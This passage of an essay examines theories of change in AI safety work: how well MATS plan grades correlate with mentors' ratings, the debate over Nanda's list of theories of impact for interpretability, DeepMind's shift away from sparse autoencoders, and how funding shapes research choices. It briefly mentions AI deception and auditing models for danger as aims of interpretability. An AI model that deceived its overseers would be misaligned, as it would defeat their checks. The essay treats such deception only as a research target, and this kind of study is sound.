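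Former trainees graded most of the plans. The summer plans averaged 74 out of 100, and trainees lost the most marks on the danger and the theory of change. In winter the median grade for the theory of change was 32 out of 40, the same as for the planned activities. The workshops and the new format may have helped, but the winter trainees were also a different group.

*Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (2026) tested whether plan grades predict anything by comparing them with mentors' ratings in three later rounds of the programme. It appears to be MATS's own work, although the site's front page names no author.

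| Round | People | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Correlation with number of publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 72 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 98 | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| 9 | 86 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Even a correlation of 0.23 is weak, and with 72 people, chance alone would produce one at least that far from zero about one time in twenty. MATS changed its marking scheme for round 9, and scores under the new version matched the mentors' assessments least.

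These results suggest that grading trainees' plans is a poor way to pick good researchers. They are weaker evidence about theories of change, because the grades covered the whole document. The mentors' ratings are also an imperfect standard, since their scores for different skills tended to rise and fall together, as they would if mentors were mostly recording a general impression. A plan could also improve someone's choice of project without impressing the mentor or leading to a paper. The analysis recommends keeping the plan because it makes trainees think, but gives no evidence for this.

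MATS also changed direction, and later records show that it followed through. After winter 2023–24, when 37% of trainees' talks were about one kind of interpretability research, it said it would reduce that share and try out at least two AI governance mentors in summer 2024, then decide from the results whether to continue. By summer 2026, applicants could choose between five tracks, including technical governance and policy and strategy. MATS had justified the change by citing a "growing consensus" that governance was important. That may have been a good reason, but it doesn't rule out that MATS was following a fashion.

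### Interpretability: a theory nobody had to submit

People also argue over theories of change when no grant application requires one. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside AI models, and it isn't obvious how this would prevent a catastrophe. Neel Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022) lists 19 arguments he had heard for how it might. Nanda, already an interpretability researcher, said he wanted to think more clearly about why the work mattered.

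The following summer, a workshop for AI researchers included an exercise on the same question, which its organiser described in *Impact stories for model internals* (2023). Many participants were already excited about interpretability, and the exercise was meant to help them work out what they were aiming for. Nanda and the organiser were both looking for reasons after people had been drawn to the work. Retrofitting can therefore happen without a funder, so finding it in a grant application doesn't prove that the funder caused it.

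A long list of arguments can look stronger than it is if many of them rest on the same assumption, so it helps to check for that before counting them. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 19 arguments has a 5% chance of being right. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62%. But Nanda warned that some of his arguments overlapped substantially. If all of them depended on researchers learning to understand a large model in detail, and the chance of that were 10%, the chance that at least one was right would be at most 10%.

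Readers of Nanda's list did examine some of the steps. One proposed use of interpretability is to audit a finished model for signs of danger. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, was more excited about using it during training, because the case for audits depended on people coordinating well in several ways. In the institute's terms, an auditor would have to find the danger, the company would have to believe it, and other companies would have to hold back too. Shah still wanted audits as well, though one commenter at first thought he was calling them useless.

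*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) began as a critique of the list and grew to cover the case for the whole field. Its author admitted overstating some claims to start a discussion, and thanked Nanda, among others, for feedback. The critique argued that interpretability was not the only way to counter deception by an AI, and it named research that the author thought had a better theory of impact. A reader commented that it mostly asserted the value of these alternatives without arguing for them. It is easier to find a weak step in someone else's theory than to produce a better one, and the alternatives had received much less scrutiny than interpretability.

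Nanda later said the list took him one to three hours to write and that several people had found it useful. He still wasn't sure how much it helped to think about theories of impact from day to day, compared with just doing good science. Either way, he preferred to keep several in mind, because planning backwards from a single theory seemed fragile.

By 2025 he was leading the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In March that year the team announced it would give lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking down a model's internal activity into concepts that people can recognise. The team had tried using them to detect harmful requests, but a simpler method had done better. In December it described a broader move from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to working on practical problems where it could measure whether its methods helped.

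This is the kind of change one would expect from the business trials, since the team tested an idea and then put less work into it. The three years of argument may have made the researchers more willing to run the test, but they gave the result as their reason for the change. The comparison with grant-funded groups isn't perfect, because a team inside a company also has managers to convince.

### Ritual, agreement or a plan out of date

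AI safety organisations may write theories of change as a ritual for funders, because they sincerely agree with their funders, or as plans they meant to follow until AI progress made them outdated. One way to distinguish between these explanations, which may not be the only ones, is to look at what organisations do when their funding is secure. If the document is a ritual, they will neglect it and carry on with the same work. If they agree with their funders, they will keep following the document and doing the same work. If AI progress has made the plan outdated, they will change their work soon after some development in AI, whether or not they need a grant.

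The trainees who neglected their MATS research plans once they had funding fit the ritual explanation best. But they were individuals partway through a short programme, and the plans were a training exercise, so their behaviour is weak evidence about what an established organisation does with a plan it has chosen for itself. AI safety funders also require little paperwork, which gives such an organisation little reason to keep up a ritual.

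Sincere agreement probably explains more than pressure from funders does, because AI safety funders and the people they fund often share a background and read the same arguments. In 2023 a reader asked whether too many MATS projects were on topics with quick, visible results. MATS replied that its choice of mentors was "somewhat conditioned on the preferences of our funders", whose priorities it largely endorsed. It also said it was looking for other funders so it could support more speculative research. Agreement and pressure therefore both influenced its choices, and even MATS might find it hard to say how much each mattered.

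Selection can also produce agreement with funders without anyone changing their mind. In 2026 MATS asked applicants to rank the risks from AI and compared their answers with a reference ranking. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (2026), from the same unsigned site, reports that among the fifth of applicants who agreed most with the reference, mentors' teams listed 15.1% as people they wanted, compared with 3.8% of the fifth who agreed least. Most of the difference arose because applicants with low agreement tended not to reach the final stage.

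MATS called this a "theory-of-change" score, but an applicant could do well without explaining how anything would reduce a risk. Applicants who know the field may have better-informed views about risk, so the result doesn't prove that MATS is choosing people for their opinions. But a programme that selects this way will tend to produce researchers whose later grant applications match what funders already believe, even if they all write what they really think.

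MIRI fits the third explanation better than the other two. It had money in the bank, changed both its plan and its staff, and cited new AI models and the public's reaction to them as reasons. But fast progress can't explain everything, because MIRI had already lost faith in its main research by the end of 2020, two years before ChatGPT, after that research had gone badly. Fast progress is also an easy excuse, since an impressive new model has usually come out by the time a project fails. An organisation can guard against this with a dated prediction of which developments in AI would make it change course.
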